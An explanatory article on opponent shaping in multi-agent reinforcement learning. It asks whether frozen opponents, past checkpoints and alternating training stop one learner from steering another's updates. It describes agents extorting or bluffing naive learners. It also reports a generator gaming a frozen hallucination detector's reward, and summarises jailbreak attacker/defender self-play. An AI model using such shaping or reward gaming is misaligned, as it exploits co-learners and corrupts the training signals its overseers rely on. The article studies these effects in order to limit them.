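# Frozen opponents, past checkpoints and fictitious self-play as barriers to influencing co-learners

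## How can one learner influence another's training?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of programs that learn by trial and error in a task they share with other learners. Each program, or agent, has a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions based on what the agent observes. The policy is usually a neural network, and the adjustable numbers inside it are its parameters. An episode is one complete play of the task, such as a game of chess or twenty rounds of a bargaining game, after which the environment totals each agent's reward. Between episodes, the training algorithm makes an update, a small change to the parameters that makes better-rewarded behaviour more likely.

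When two agents train together, the games one of them plays are also the other's training data. An agent's behaviour in one episode therefore affects its opponent's updates, and so how the opponent plays and how much reward the agent can earn in later episodes. This route is the cross-episode channel. Developers often replace the live opponent with a frozen snapshot, checkpoints sampled from earlier in the run, the average of past play, or a large population. They usually do this for stability, but each practice also weakens the channel and some may close it. Few studies have directly tested these practices as barriers, so most conclusions about them rest on the mechanics of the algorithms, game theory, experiments with agents built to steer other learners, and ablations (training runs that leave out one ingredient to see what changes).

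Self-play is training in which an agent's opponents come from its own training run. In one version, two separate networks play each other and both keep learning, so each has a live co-learner. Recent work with language models often uses a single network for both players, so the opponent improves as the policy does. *SPIRAL* (2025), a method for training language models on zero-sum games (one side's gain is the other's loss), gives both players the same parameters. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) does the same and uses a system prompt to tell the model which player it is. *SPELL* (2025) distinguishes methods that train several models together from methods in which one model takes several roles.

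### The path through an update

Let agent A have parameters θ and agent B parameters φ. Write U(θ, φ) for the reward A can expect in an episode and V(θ, φ) for the reward B can expect. Suppose B is a naive learner, which means that B's update treats A as a fixed part of the environment. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, write such an update as a step uphill on the learner's own expected reward:

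φ_next = φ + α · ∂V(θ, φ)/∂φ

Here α is the step size. B's update rule doesn't account for A's learning, but its gradient still depends on θ. If A had played differently, B would have collected different experience and updated in a different direction. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) also point out that an agent's actions change the observation histories on which the others base their updates.

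Now take A's reward in the next episode, U(θ, φ_next), and ask how it changes with θ. For simplicity, A keeps the same policy in both episodes. By the chain rule there are two parts:

dU(θ, φ_next)/dθ = ∂U/∂θ + (∂U/∂φ_next) · (∂φ_next/∂θ)

The direct part, ∂U/∂θ, is what A gains by playing better against the updated B. The other part, the influence, is how much a change in A's behaviour changes B's update, multiplied by how much A's reward depends on B's updated parameters. From the update rule, ∂φ_next/∂θ equals α · ∂²V/∂θ∂φ, so the influence is zero if B's step size α is zero or if A's behaviour cannot change the gradient B follows.

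In a prisoner's dilemma, each player cooperates or defects. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. If A cooperates with probability p and B with probability q, B's expected reward is 1 + 3p − q. Its slope in q is −1 whatever p is, so A cannot influence B's learning in a single round. In a repeated game, A can influence it by responding to B's previous move. Suppose A cooperates with probability a after B cooperates and with probability b after B defects. Over a long game, A then cooperates at the rate b + (a − b)q, and the slope of B's reward becomes 3(a − b) − 1. B's naive update therefore moves towards cooperation when a − b exceeds one third and towards defection when it is below one third.

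Whether reciprocating benefits A depends on how far ahead one looks. Suppose A copies B's last move (a = 1, b = 0), and B starts at q = 0.5 with a step size of 0.1. In the current episode, only the direct part exists, and A's reward changes with a at a rate of −0.5, so returning cooperation lowers A's reward. After one update by B, the direct part for that episode is −0.7 and the influence is +0.6. After two updates, they are −0.9 and +1.2, so the net effect of reciprocating on A's reward in that episode is positive.

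### LOLA and M-FOS

Foerster and colleagues put the influence term into an agent's own gradient. Their method, LOLA, was by their account the first in multi-agent reinforcement learning that aimed to shape how other agents learn, a practice now called opponent shaping. A LOLA agent predicts its opponent's next naive step and differentiates through that step with respect to its own parameters. LOLA omits a small correction for the opponent's upcoming step, which appears when the direct part of the gradient is expanded around the opponent's current parameters. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) restores this correction as a key to making shaping stable.

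In an iterated prisoner's dilemma that gave each player −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, pairs of naive learners with exact gradients ended at −1.98 per step. Pairs of LOLA agents ended at −1.06, mostly by playing tit-for-tat. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, it got −1.28 and the naive learner got −1.54. Both did better than a pair of naive learners, but the LOLA agent, which was shaping the other's learning, gained more.

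LOLA looks one opponent update ahead and needs the opponent's parameters or an estimate of them. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) call this short lookahead myopic in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*. Their alternative, M-FOS, changes the reward the agent is trained on. They define a meta-game in which each step is a whole episode of the original game, followed by an opponent update. The agent's score is its total reward over many such steps (100 in the matrix games), and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm or a genetic algorithm maximises that total. The method doesn't differentiate through the opponent's update, but the agent is still rewarded for influencing it because the total includes episodes played after the opponent updates.

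The longer horizon made a large difference. Against a naive learner in the same prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS averaged −0.51 and its opponent −2.14. Always defecting would have guaranteed the opponent at least −2. Lu and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the naive learner's lag, since one gradient step does not reach the best reply. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the opponent became cooperative, then alternated between an extortion-like policy and plain defection while the opponent's updates trailed behind. M-FOS had access to both players' parameters in that game. In the Coin Game, a grid-world dilemma, it had only the record of past play and still scored 44.26 to its opponent's −24.62.

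Large training batches do little to protect a naive learner from influence. Meulemans and colleagues show that averaging over B games gives each single action a weight of only about 1/B, but the same policy plays all B games, so its many small effects add up. A shaping algorithm has to sum these effects instead of averaging them, and must scale down the current episode's return to match. Meulemans and colleagues found that M-FOS gives too much weight to the current episode. Later work has made shaping easier to add to standard training code. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes Advantage Alignment, which needs only a modified advantage (the estimate of how much better an action was than expected) inside PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

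### A test with language models

These results might still be limited to tiny policies with exact gradients. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tested shaping with two copies of Gemma 2, a language model with two billion parameters, and trained small adapters on each copy with PPO. Each trial had five episodes of twenty rounds, run in five parallel games. The opponent was a naive learner that updated after every episode, and its prompt contained the rules and the previous round's moves. The shaper updated only at the end of the trial, after five opponent updates, to maximize its reward over the whole trial. Its prompt also included a running count of every outcome, kept across episodes.

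They used four two-player games and one variant. The prisoner's dilemma had the 3, 1, 4 and 0 payoffs of the worked example. In matching pennies one player wins a point from the other when the coins match and loses one when they differ. In chicken, going straight against a player who swerves pays 3 to 1, two swerves pay 2 each, and a collision costs both players 5. In the stag hunt, hunting stag together pays 4 each, while a lone stag hunter gets nothing. The variant was a prisoner's dilemma that paid the shaper 6 for mutual cooperation and left the opponent's payoffs alone. After training, each pair played 100 games. The average rewards per round were:

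| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Naive opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 and 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 and 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 and 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, shaper paid 6 for mutual cooperation | 1.00 and 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the top row, the opponent could have secured at least 1 per round by always defecting, but training had left it cooperating almost every time with an agent that almost never cooperated back. In the stag hunt, the same method helped both players, because the shaper's own best outcome required a partner who also hunted stag. Whether shaping harms or helps the other learner therefore depends on the shaper's payoffs.

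To test whether the shaper's richer prompt could explain the result, Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one of two naive learners a count of the outcomes so far in the current episode. The prisoner's dilemma stayed at mutual defection and matching pennies stayed near zero. In chicken, the better-informed player seemed to gain, with 2.60 against 1.38, but the advantage reversed to 1.00 against 3.00 when they relabelled the opponent's moves, which also changed its starting behaviour. Extra information within an episode therefore does not produce shaping. The test does not separate the effect of memory across episodes from that of reward across episodes, since the shaper had both and the better-informed naive learner had neither.

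There are other reasons for caution about the size of the effect. The shaper's learning rate and some other settings varied from game to game, while the naive learners mostly kept one configuration. The experiment used only one small model, and the agents gave single-token answers in games with two moves. It is good evidence that one language model can strongly influence another through this channel, but it provides little evidence about how often such influence would arise in a training run not designed to produce it.

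### An open path, a reward for using it, and its use

A path of influence exists if A's behaviour alters B's update and B's update alters A's later reward. Whether the training signal rewards A for using that path is a separate question, and so is whether A does use it.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) draw a similar distinction in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive for a behaviour present if the behaviour would raise performance, revealed if the learner would come to perform it given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the learner actually performs it. Their example is a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. If some readers are easier to predict than others, an incentive to drive the rest away is present. An algorithm that gets no information about how its choices change the audience will behave as if the incentive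 did not exist. An algorithm that does get this information may still not pursue the incentive, perhaps because it cannot identify which articles drive readers away.

Ordinary per-episode training lets one learner influence another's updates but doesn't reward it for doing so. In the language-model baselines, the naive opponent in the prisoner's dilemma ran the same update rule whether it faced a shaper or another naive learner, so it could be influenced in both cases. Only the agent whose reward spanned the opponent's updates used that influence, and the naive pairs settled into mutual defection.

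Self-play with shared parameters follows the same pattern. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model on synthesised zero-sum games. Each seat maximises its expected return from the current episode against a copy of the current model, no gradient passes through that copy, and a single update combines what both seats have learned. Each episode changes the network that will later play as the opponent, but the objective does not include returns from later episodes. There is also less to gain from influencing the opponent, because the same network plays both seats and whatever it wins in one it loses in the other. Blocking the gradient does not by itself prevent influence, since M-FOS also shapes its opponent without taking a gradient through it.

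Ordinary training can teach an agent some kinds of influence. A policy with memory can adapt to its opponent during an episode without changing its parameters, so an agent that steers this adaptation can gain reward before the episode ends. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained a sequence model against a wide range of fixed strategies until it could identify its opponent and respond within a single game of 100 rounds. A new agent, trained against that model only to maximize its own reward in the episode, learned to extort it. This is shaping, but it happens within the episode and doesn't act through parameter updates, so it is separate from the cross-episode channel.

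A barrier against cross-episode influence is redundant only while the agent's reward stops at the end of each episode, so that training gives no reward for such influence. Developers can extend the reward past that point deliberately, as in M-FOS, or accidentally, for instance in a continual-learning system whose opponents update while its own return is still accumulating. Selection above the level of ordinary updates can also reward results over many episodes, and Krueger and colleagues found that it sometimes brings out far-sighted behaviour in learners meant to be short-sighted. An agent might also have learned to steer others in earlier training. None of these experiments tests that case, but a reward signal that neither rewards nor penalises influence would do little to remove the habit. Krueger and colleagues note in a footnote that hiding an incentive does not prohibit the behaviour,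 which can still occur incidentally. A barrier that removes the path of influence would hold in all these cases, because it does not depend on what the agent is rewarded for.

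## What does a frozen opponent remove?

To freeze an opponent, a developer saves a copy of its policy, called a snapshot, and trains the other agent against that copy. The snapshot still chooses actions in every game, but its parameters stay the same however those games turn out. Suppose B's parameters stay at φ̄ while A trains. B's next parameters are then φ̄ whatever A does, so ∂φ_next/∂θ is zero and only the direct part of A's derivative is left:

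dU(θ, φ̄)/dθ = ∂U/∂θ

This holds even if A's training rewards it for results over many episodes, as M-FOS does. Over N episodes against the same snapshot, a policy θ earns N · U(θ, φ̄) in expectation, so the policy that earns the most in total also earns the most in a single episode. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma example, reciprocating eventually benefited A only because B kept updating. If B is frozen at cooperating half the time, reciprocating lowers A's reward at a rate of 0.5 in every episode, so the total loss grows with the number of episodes.

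Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Guided Skill Discovery Through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, express the same fact in the terms of reinforcement learning. They trained simulated robots to box, fence and play air hockey against earlier versions of themselves. In a two-player game, the next state s′ depends on the current state s, the agent's action a and the opponent's action b. If the opponent follows a fixed policy π_B, one can average over its actions:

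P̃(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π_B(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b)

The robots' actions are continuous, so Rho and colleagues write an integral in place of the sum. They average the reward in the same way. The result is a Markov decision process, the standard model of a single agent acting in an environment with fixed rules. The opponent's behaviour is now part of those rules. A can learn to exploit the snapshot's weaknesses, just as it can learn to use a slope in the terrain, but it cannot change the snapshot's policy.

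The rules stay fixed only until the next refresh, when the developer replaces the snapshot. Rho and colleagues describe self-play as repeatedly changing the agent's decision problem. Their system picked new opponents every 200 updates and saved the current policy as a possible future opponent every 2,000. A's behaviour can affect which policies it meets after a refresh, so the proof covers only the time between refreshes.

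### Alternating training

The simplest schedule with refreshes trains the two agents in turn:

1. B is frozen at φ₀. A trains against it and finishes the phase with parameters θ₁.
2. A is frozen at θ₁. B trains against it for K updates and finishes with φ₁.
3. B is frozen at φ₁, and A trains again, starting from θ₁.

B trained against θ₁ throughout step 2, so φ₁ depends on θ₁, and A's reward in step 3 depends on φ₁. The cross-episode channel therefore still exists, but it now operates between phases. The training signal in step 1 was U(θ, φ₀), which does not include φ₁, so ordinary training does not select θ₁ for its effect on B.

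A small game shows how far the two can come apart. A chooses Up or Down, B chooses Left or Right, and each cell gives A's payoff first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Up earns A exactly 1 more than Down whatever B does, so A learns Up in any phase against a frozen B. B's best reply to Up is Left. Once the pair reaches Up and Left, further alternation changes nothing, and A earns 2 per episode. If A instead finishes its phase on Down, B trains against Down and switches to Right. A then starts its next phase with B frozen on Right, where Up earns A 4.

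With phases of 100 episodes, the ordinary course earns A 200 per phase. Suppose A plays Up for 99 episodes and then finishes on Down, so that Down is the policy in the snapshot B trains against. That phase earns 199. If B's phase is long enough for it to switch, A's next phase earns 399, even if A again finishes on Down to keep B on Right. B cannot react to A's return to Up, because B is frozen while it happens. (The games played during B's phases pay A about 3 each. If A's total included them, its long-run average would be about 3.5.)

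Game theorists have long studied this structure as the Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. Lecture slides from Duke University use the same payoffs to teach it. Committing to Down earns the leader 3, compared with 2 at the equilibrium when both players move simultaneously. Committing to an even mix of Up and Down leaves the follower indifferent and earns the leader 3.5 if the follower picks Right. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) uses a version with every leader payoff lowered by 1, in a study of how airport police should plan patrols that attackers can observe. The paper also explains that commitment cannot hurt the leader in general, provided that an indifferent follower chooses what suits the leader, because the leader can always commit to its equilibrium strategy and do at least as well as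 at equilibrium.

Korzhyk and colleagues note that commitment and simultaneous play have the same solution in two-player zero-sum games. A leader who has to stick with its policy therefore gains nothing from committing when the follower responds fully. Much self-play uses zero-sum games, so this result offers some protection, but only partial protection. Naive learners take small steps and don't respond fully, which is how shapers could win at matching pennies in the experiments described earlier. Also, under alternation, A doesn't have to stick with its policy in the next phase.

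A learner that could see A's payoffs might recognise Down as a bluff, but B's update has no access to them. *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* (Schipper, 2015) calls such learners uncoupled, because their learning rule ignores the other player's payoffs. In its example, the row player repeatedly chooses an action that is worse for her whatever her opponent does. This leads an uncoupled learner to a reply that gives her 15, compared with 13 from honest play. The paper proves that every uncoupled rule that reaches equilibrium in all finite games is vulnerable to this. Averaged over all games, a player facing such a rule can secure at least what a Stackelberg leader would get. The result assumes a teacher who cares only about long-run average reward, which is very different from an agent rewarded episode by episode. It also has exceptions, such as games in which one outcome is the best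 for both players.

### A frozen policy can still teach

A cannot influence B's learning while B is frozen, but a frozen A can greatly influence a B that is training. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) provides the evidence. It tested several methods, including the Good Shepherd, an earlier shaping method whose agent has no memory and keeps the same parameters while its co-player learns. Its designers choose those parameters according to how much reward the agent earns over the co-player's whole course of learning.

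In one of the test games, players collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins on a grid, then meet to play a prisoner's dilemma. The mix of coins each player holds is its strategy. The fixed Good Shepherd policy earned 16.16 per episode against new naive learners, which earned 24.35. As a control, Khan and colleagues froze a policy from a pair of naive learners that had finished training together, then trained a new naive learner against it. The frozen policy earned 6.33 and the learner 6.96, not much more than the 5.56 that naive learners each earned when they trained together.

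The comparison matches the second step of alternating training, in which B learns against a frozen A. A policy from ordinary training helped its owner little when another agent learned against it, while a policy chosen for its effect on the learner helped a great deal. The evidence comes from a single game, and Khan and colleagues used the control to check that their shaping results were genuine, not to study refreshes. It still supports the algebra's suggestion that the refresh leaves A a usable way to influence B, which ordinary training doesn't find.

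### Why longer phases can strengthen the influence

Within the phase in which A trains, keeping the opponent frozen for longer makes the arrangement safer. The length of B's phase, however, determines how far B moves in response to the policy A left behind.

In the Up/Down game, suppose B starts on Left and each update raises its probability of Right by 0.1 times the slope of its reward. If A has finished on Down, the slope is 1. A's rewards per episode after B's phase are then:

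| Updates in B's phase | B's probability of Right | A keeps playing Down | A switches to Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

Finishing on Down gains A only 0.2 per episode after a single update, even if A switches back to Up, and 2 after ten updates. Further updates don't increase the reward in the table, but they let A influence B with a less extreme policy. With ten updates, A has to finish on Down with certainty to move B all the way. With a hundred, playing Down 55 per cent of the time is enough, because B has time to follow a much weaker slope.

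Freezing A during B's phase adds to this effect. When both agents learn at once, A must keep playing Down while B learns, and gives up 1 in each of those episodes. Under alternation, A's snapshot plays Down throughout B's training, and those games don't affect A's updates.

Researchers who want the leader's solution use the same fact deliberately. *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats training as a Stackelberg game. Its algorithms approximate the follower's best response by taking many optimisation steps for the follower each time the leader changes. A long training phase for B unintentionally creates the same arrangement, with B as the follower.

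*Stackelberg POMDP* (2022) gives the leader an incentive to account for the follower's response by placing the follower's whole learning procedure inside the leader's environment, so that the leader's return includes play after the follower has adapted. The leader still faces a single-agent problem, although part of its state is hidden. Reducing the game to a single-agent problem therefore does not by itself remove the influence, which depends on whether the environment contains the opponent's policy or its learning procedure.

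A leader rewarded in this way may still fail to learn. *Oracles & Followers* (2022) gives what it describes as the first demonstration that reinforcement learning can provably diverge when opponents best-respond immediately. The Up/Down game shows a simpler difficulty. A fully responding B plays Left whenever A's probability of Up is above one half and Right whenever it is below. Most small changes to A's policy therefore have no effect on B, so an agent that learns by small steps gets little sign that Down would bring more reward.

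Longer phases also mean fewer refreshes in a run of fixed length, and so fewer chances for influence. No experiment in these works varies the phase length and measures how strongly one agent steers the other, so the claim that longer phases strengthen the influence is based on how the training works and on Stackelberg theory.

### When the co-player stops learning

Khan and colleagues ran a test that bears on how an agent that has already learned to shape others behaves when its opponent freezes. Their method, Shaper, is a recurrent network. Like the language-model shaper described earlier, it carries a memory of what it has observed through all the episodes of a trial and updates its parameters only when the trial ends.

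Khan and colleagues trained Shaper against naive learners in an iterated prisoner's dilemma, with −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection, and 0 and −3 when only one player defects. In the test, the co-player stopped updating after two episodes, something Shaper had not met in training. From then on there was nothing left to shape, and the best course was to exploit whatever policy the co-player had been left with. The average rewards per step were:

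| Agent | Its reward | Co-player's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Shaper, with memory across episodes | −0.8 | −2.0 |
| Shaper without memory across episodes | −1.25 | −1.75 |

With memory across episodes, Shaper changed its play after the co-player stopped learning. It settled into defection whether the co-player had frozen while defecting or while cooperating. An agent without this memory kept using its shaping strategy, which lowered its own reward, because it could not compare episodes and so could not notice that the co-player had stopped changing.

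The size of the gap is less certain than it looks in the table. Khan and colleagues label the weaker agent as Shaper without memory across episodes, but they describe the test as a comparison between Shaper and the Good Shepherd, and their plots show that method. The Good Shepherd also lacks memory within an episode, so the lack of memory across episodes may not explain the whole gap.

Shaper earned −0.1 in the same game against co-players that never stopped learning, and those co-players earned −2.8. The freeze seems to have removed much of Shaper's advantage. Shaping may explain little of the advantage that remained, because an agent that always defects against a policy frozen at cooperating half the time earns −1 without influencing anyone's learning.

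For a developer who relies on freezing, the more important result is that the agent without memory kept using its shaping strategy after freezing the opponent had removed the payoff from shaping. Shaper's parameters were also fixed in this test. If it had kept training against the frozen co-player, its updates would have favoured exploitation over the old strategy, though the test doesn't show how quickly.

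### Fixed weights and changing behaviour

So far we have assumed that fixing B's parameters also fixes how it behaves. This assumption can fail if B's policy has memory, because a recurrent network or a language model may infer what kind of opponent it faces and substantially change how it plays while its weights stay fixed.

A's problem still reduces to a single-agent one if we count B's memory as part of the environment's state. A cannot observe this memory, but its actions can change it. If the memory is cleared after each episode, A cannot influence B's behavior in later episodes, but it can still learn to steer B within an episode.

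Weis and colleagues, whose frozen sequence model was extorted in the experiment described earlier, also examined where such adaptation comes from. They trained the model against opponents that did not learn. Each opponent's strategy was defined by five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Training against varied opponents can therefore produce a policy that keeps adapting after its weights are frozen, even if the opponents never adapt.

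The game was a prisoner's dilemma in which each player received 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector received 2 and the other player −1. The agent that extorted this model scored about 0.9 per round with a training method that plans using a learned model of the game. When both sides used a standard reinforcement learning method, it scored about 1.25, which is more than mutual cooperation gives. Weis and colleagues caution that the higher score may come from a complex adversarial strategy, since play was irregular, whereas the lower one looked like regular extortion.

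Weis and colleagues ran two further experiments to test whether the variety of opponents mattered. In one, two learning agents trained only against each other. In the other, the agents still met varied opponents but received a description of each one at the start, so they did not need to identify it. Both times the agents ended in mutual defection, whereas agents that had to identify varied opponents ended in cooperation. Weis and colleagues conclude that agents have no incentive to learn to adapt without a varied set of opponents to tell apart. The evidence for this conclusion is indirect, because the comparison measured cooperation, not adaptation. For the planning method, removing the varied opponents also changed the pretraining data.

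Developers who want a robust agent often train it against many different snapshots, and the sequence model learned to adapt from this kind of variety. A snapshot of such an agent has fixed weights but is easier to steer within a game than a simple policy would be, which complicates the case for freezing. Weis and colleagues point out that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current chatbots, already learn from context and train on very diverse data. A frozen language model that sees the whole history of a game is likely to adapt in the same way.

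Memory that persists between episodes is a more serious problem, because it reopens the cross-episode channel. An opponent with such memory can carry the effects of one episode into the next without any change to its weights. When Khan and colleagues paired trained shaping agents with each other and made no gradient updates on either side, those with memory across episodes, Shaper and M-FOS, still changed their policies during a trial. The naive learners in the same work started each episode with a blank memory, so freezing their parameters did close the channel. A language-model agent that keeps notes or a running transcript between games could, like Shaper, carry effects from one game to the next with its weights frozen.

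Some systems also have more than one set of parameters to freeze. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) train one network to serve as a learning rule. After every match, it uses the agent's experience to update the parameters of a second network, which plays the game. To make the rule harder to exploit, they run six rounds in which they first train an exploiter against the fixed rule, then train the rule for another 200 steps against a mixture that includes the exploiter. While the rule is fixed, it still updates the playing network after each match, and the exploiter's reward covers the agent's whole lifetime of matches. The exploiter therefore faces an opponent that is still learning and has an incentive to shape it, even though the network that governs the learning is frozen.

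## What does training against a frozen opponent cost?

An agent that trains against a frozen opponent learns the best response to one policy. That response may work badly against other opponents, and the agent learns little from further games after finding it.

*Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Orsula, 2024) compares two agents trained with the same algorithm and settings for a robot air hockey competition. One trained only against a baseline agent that the organisers supplied, and the other trained by self-play. The first beat the baseline by an average score of 14.5 to 0.1, while the self-play agent beat it by 6.1 to 0.2. But the self-play agent won 14.3 to 0.7 when the two trained agents met, so their results against the baseline had pointed to the wrong agent as the stronger one.

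The self-play agent also trained against frozen opponents, so freezing alone doesn't explain this defeat. It drew an opponent at random for each episode from a pool of up to 25, and Orsula added a new version to the pool every 1,000 episodes. The result therefore measures the disadvantage of training against a single opponent that never changes. The comparison used one agent of each kind.

### Attackers and defenders that train alone

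Language models show the same narrowness when they train to attack or defend against a fixed opponent. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had one model play both sides of a game. The attacker rewrites a request to get the defender to give a harmful answer or refuse something harmless. The defender answers the rewritten request, and a separate model judges the result. Liu and colleagues compared this co-training with training only an attacker against a fixed defender and training only a defender on a fixed set of attacks. For the defender, a fixed set of attacks is much the same as a frozen attacker, because the attacker moves first and the game ends with the defender's answer.

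The attacker with a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86.3 per cent of its attacks, based on GPT-4o's sorting of them into 35 known tactics. The co-trained attacker used no tactic in more than 30 per cent of its attacks. The attacker with the fixed defender kept producing variants of a "disinformation campaign" request even when it started from unrelated seeds.

The defender trained on fixed attacks soon became almost perfectly harmless in training but did less well elsewhere. For Qwen2.5-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, the share of harmful requests that succeeded on four benchmarks was:

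| Benchmark | Before training | Defender trained on fixed attacks | Co-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, disguised requests | 74.2% | 51.4% | 27.2% |
| WildGuardTest, disguised requests | 16.9% | 9.4% | 5.4% |
| DAN, jailbreak prompts | 21.7% | 12.2% | 4.0% |
| HarmBench, plain requests | 5.6% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The fixed attacks were enough to teach the model to refuse plain requests, but co-training helped much more with disguised ones. Both methods made the model worse at general conversation, and Liu and colleagues fixed this by mixing in ordinary fine-tuning examples. With those examples, the gap on WildJailbreak narrowed to 50.5 versus 37.2 per cent, and the gap on DAN disappeared.

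The comparison also changes more than whether the opponent adapts. The co-trained defender shares its parameters with the attacker, so it learns from attacking as well as defending. Training a defender alongside a separate attacker would show how much of the benefit comes from facing an opponent that keeps learning.

Liu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect gaps in a defence trained against a fixed attacker. If the defender can always refuse a prompt and receive a reward of zero, then at equilibrium its reward is at least zero on every prompt. If a prompt gave it less, the attacker would switch to that prompt, and the defender would do better to refuse it. Against a frozen attacker, only the prompts that attacker sends affect the defender's reward, so the defender has no incentive to handle other prompts well. But the guarantee applies at equilibrium, which co-training may not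 reach.

### When the opponent stops getting harder

A frozen opponent can also become too easy to provide a useful training signal. Suppose a win earns 1, a loss earns −1, and the agent wins with probability p. Training algorithms commonly subtract the agent's average reward, here 2p − 1, so that only results better or worse than average change the policy. A win then counts for 2(1 − p) and a loss for −2p, so the average size of the signal is 4p(1 − p). This is 1 when the agent wins half its games, 0.19 when it wins 95 per cent, 0.04 when it wins 99 per cent, and zero when it always wins or always loses.

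Self-play keeps the agent close to the middle of this range. *SPIRAL* compared it with training against a random player and two fixed language models, Mistral-Small-3 and Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, using noughts and crosses, a small poker game and a negotiation game. The model trained against Gemini won none of its games at step 16, 37.5 per cent at step 128 and 62.5 per cent at step 384. At the same steps, the self-play model won between 50.9 and 52.3 per cent of its games against the version of itself from 16 steps earlier.

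*SPIRAL* presents the rising win rate as a sign that the model is exploiting its opponent instead of continuing to learn. The win rates alone can't establish this, since any successful training against a fixed opponent raises them, and a model playing a near-copy of itself will win about half its games whether or not it is improving. Reasoning benchmarks and games outside the training set provide better evidence. The models trained against Gemini and Mistral improved on these at first, then levelled off with smaller gains than self-play produced, while training against the random player ended in collapse.

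At a win rate of 62.5 per cent, the formula above gives a signal of 0.94, close to its maximum. A shortage of losses to learn from therefore doesn't seem to explain the plateau, unless the model nearly always won some of the games included in the average. More likely, beating Gemini increasingly depended on habits that worked only against Gemini.

A frozen opponent can be a good match for the learner. Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*, had a seven-billion-parameter model play 1,000 episodes of each of six games against opponents of different strengths: a random player, a search program at six settings and the model itself. Before training, the model won about 57 per cent of its games against the random player, about half against itself, and from 35 down to 5 per cent against the search program as the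 program got stronger. The version trained on the games against itself improved the most against a separate set of test opponents.

In this experiment, the model played all its games before updating, so even its "self-play" opponent stayed fixed while it gathered data. The benefit must have come from something other than a live learner, and the obvious candidate is that the players were closely matched. Zhang and colleagues found that games against much weaker or stronger opponents contained fewer distinct actions and a less even mix of good and bad ones. When they duplicated examples from games against the weakest search program to match the amount of self-play data, performance got worse. Duplicates add no new situations, so more games might still have helped. The findings suggest that a developer could keep much of the value of self-play by freezing a recent copy of the agent and replacing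 it before it becomes too easy to beat.

### Two recent systems that freeze and refresh

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Self-Play*, use alternating freezing to train a detector of unsupported claims. They start a generator and a detector from the same small language model and repeat two stages:

1. They freeze the detector and train the generator to write answers that the supplied documents don't support. The detector checks each answer ten times. The generator's reward is the share of checks that miss the false claim, or zero if all ten miss it, so it aims for answers that are hard but possible to detect.
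2. They freeze the generator and train the detector on its answers, mixed with faithful ones.

On a human-labelled hallucination benchmark, the detector started with an F1 score of 67.4 (F1 combines the share of hallucinations a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct). It reached 72.9 after one round, 73.8 after two and 74.3 after three, almost level with GPT-4o's 74.5. Most of the gain came in the first round because, according to Yang and colleagues, the updated generator's hallucinations become too easy for the detector after just one round.

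They also tested a generator that never changes. On a different set of benchmarks, the detector's score rose from 82.5 to 83.8 and then 84.4 when the generator kept training. With an untrained generator in both rounds and the same amount of detector training, the score rose to 83.3 and then fell to 73.6. A weakening training signal would explain a stall better than a fall of almost ten points, and the experiment doesn't identify the cause. It also doesn't isolate the benefit of updating the generator between rounds, because the fixed generator had never been trained. A fairer test would train the generator for one round and keep that version for the second.

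A frozen judge can have weaknesses too. Without extra checks, Yang and colleagues' generator learned to earn reward by writing correct answers. The detector rightly found no hallucination in most of them, but the reward counted these results as misses. All 500 test answers earned a positive reward, yet none of the ten that the researchers read by hand contained a hallucination. With the checks, nine of ten did, and only 91 of the 500 earned a positive reward. The detector trains on these answers next, with every one labelled as a hallucination, so exploiting one snapshot can damage the training of its successor, even though the generator's reward doesn't depend on that damage.

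In the exploratory part of *Beyond Successful Play*, a study of how well language models predict their opponents, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) trained a model against a frozen copy of itself. Their hide-and-seek game is structured like matching pennies, with the seeker trying to match the hider's choice. The model first played four 50-round matches in each role against the frozen copy, and was then updated 75 times on the recorded matches. The previous version of the model became the next frozen opponent, and the process ran three times.

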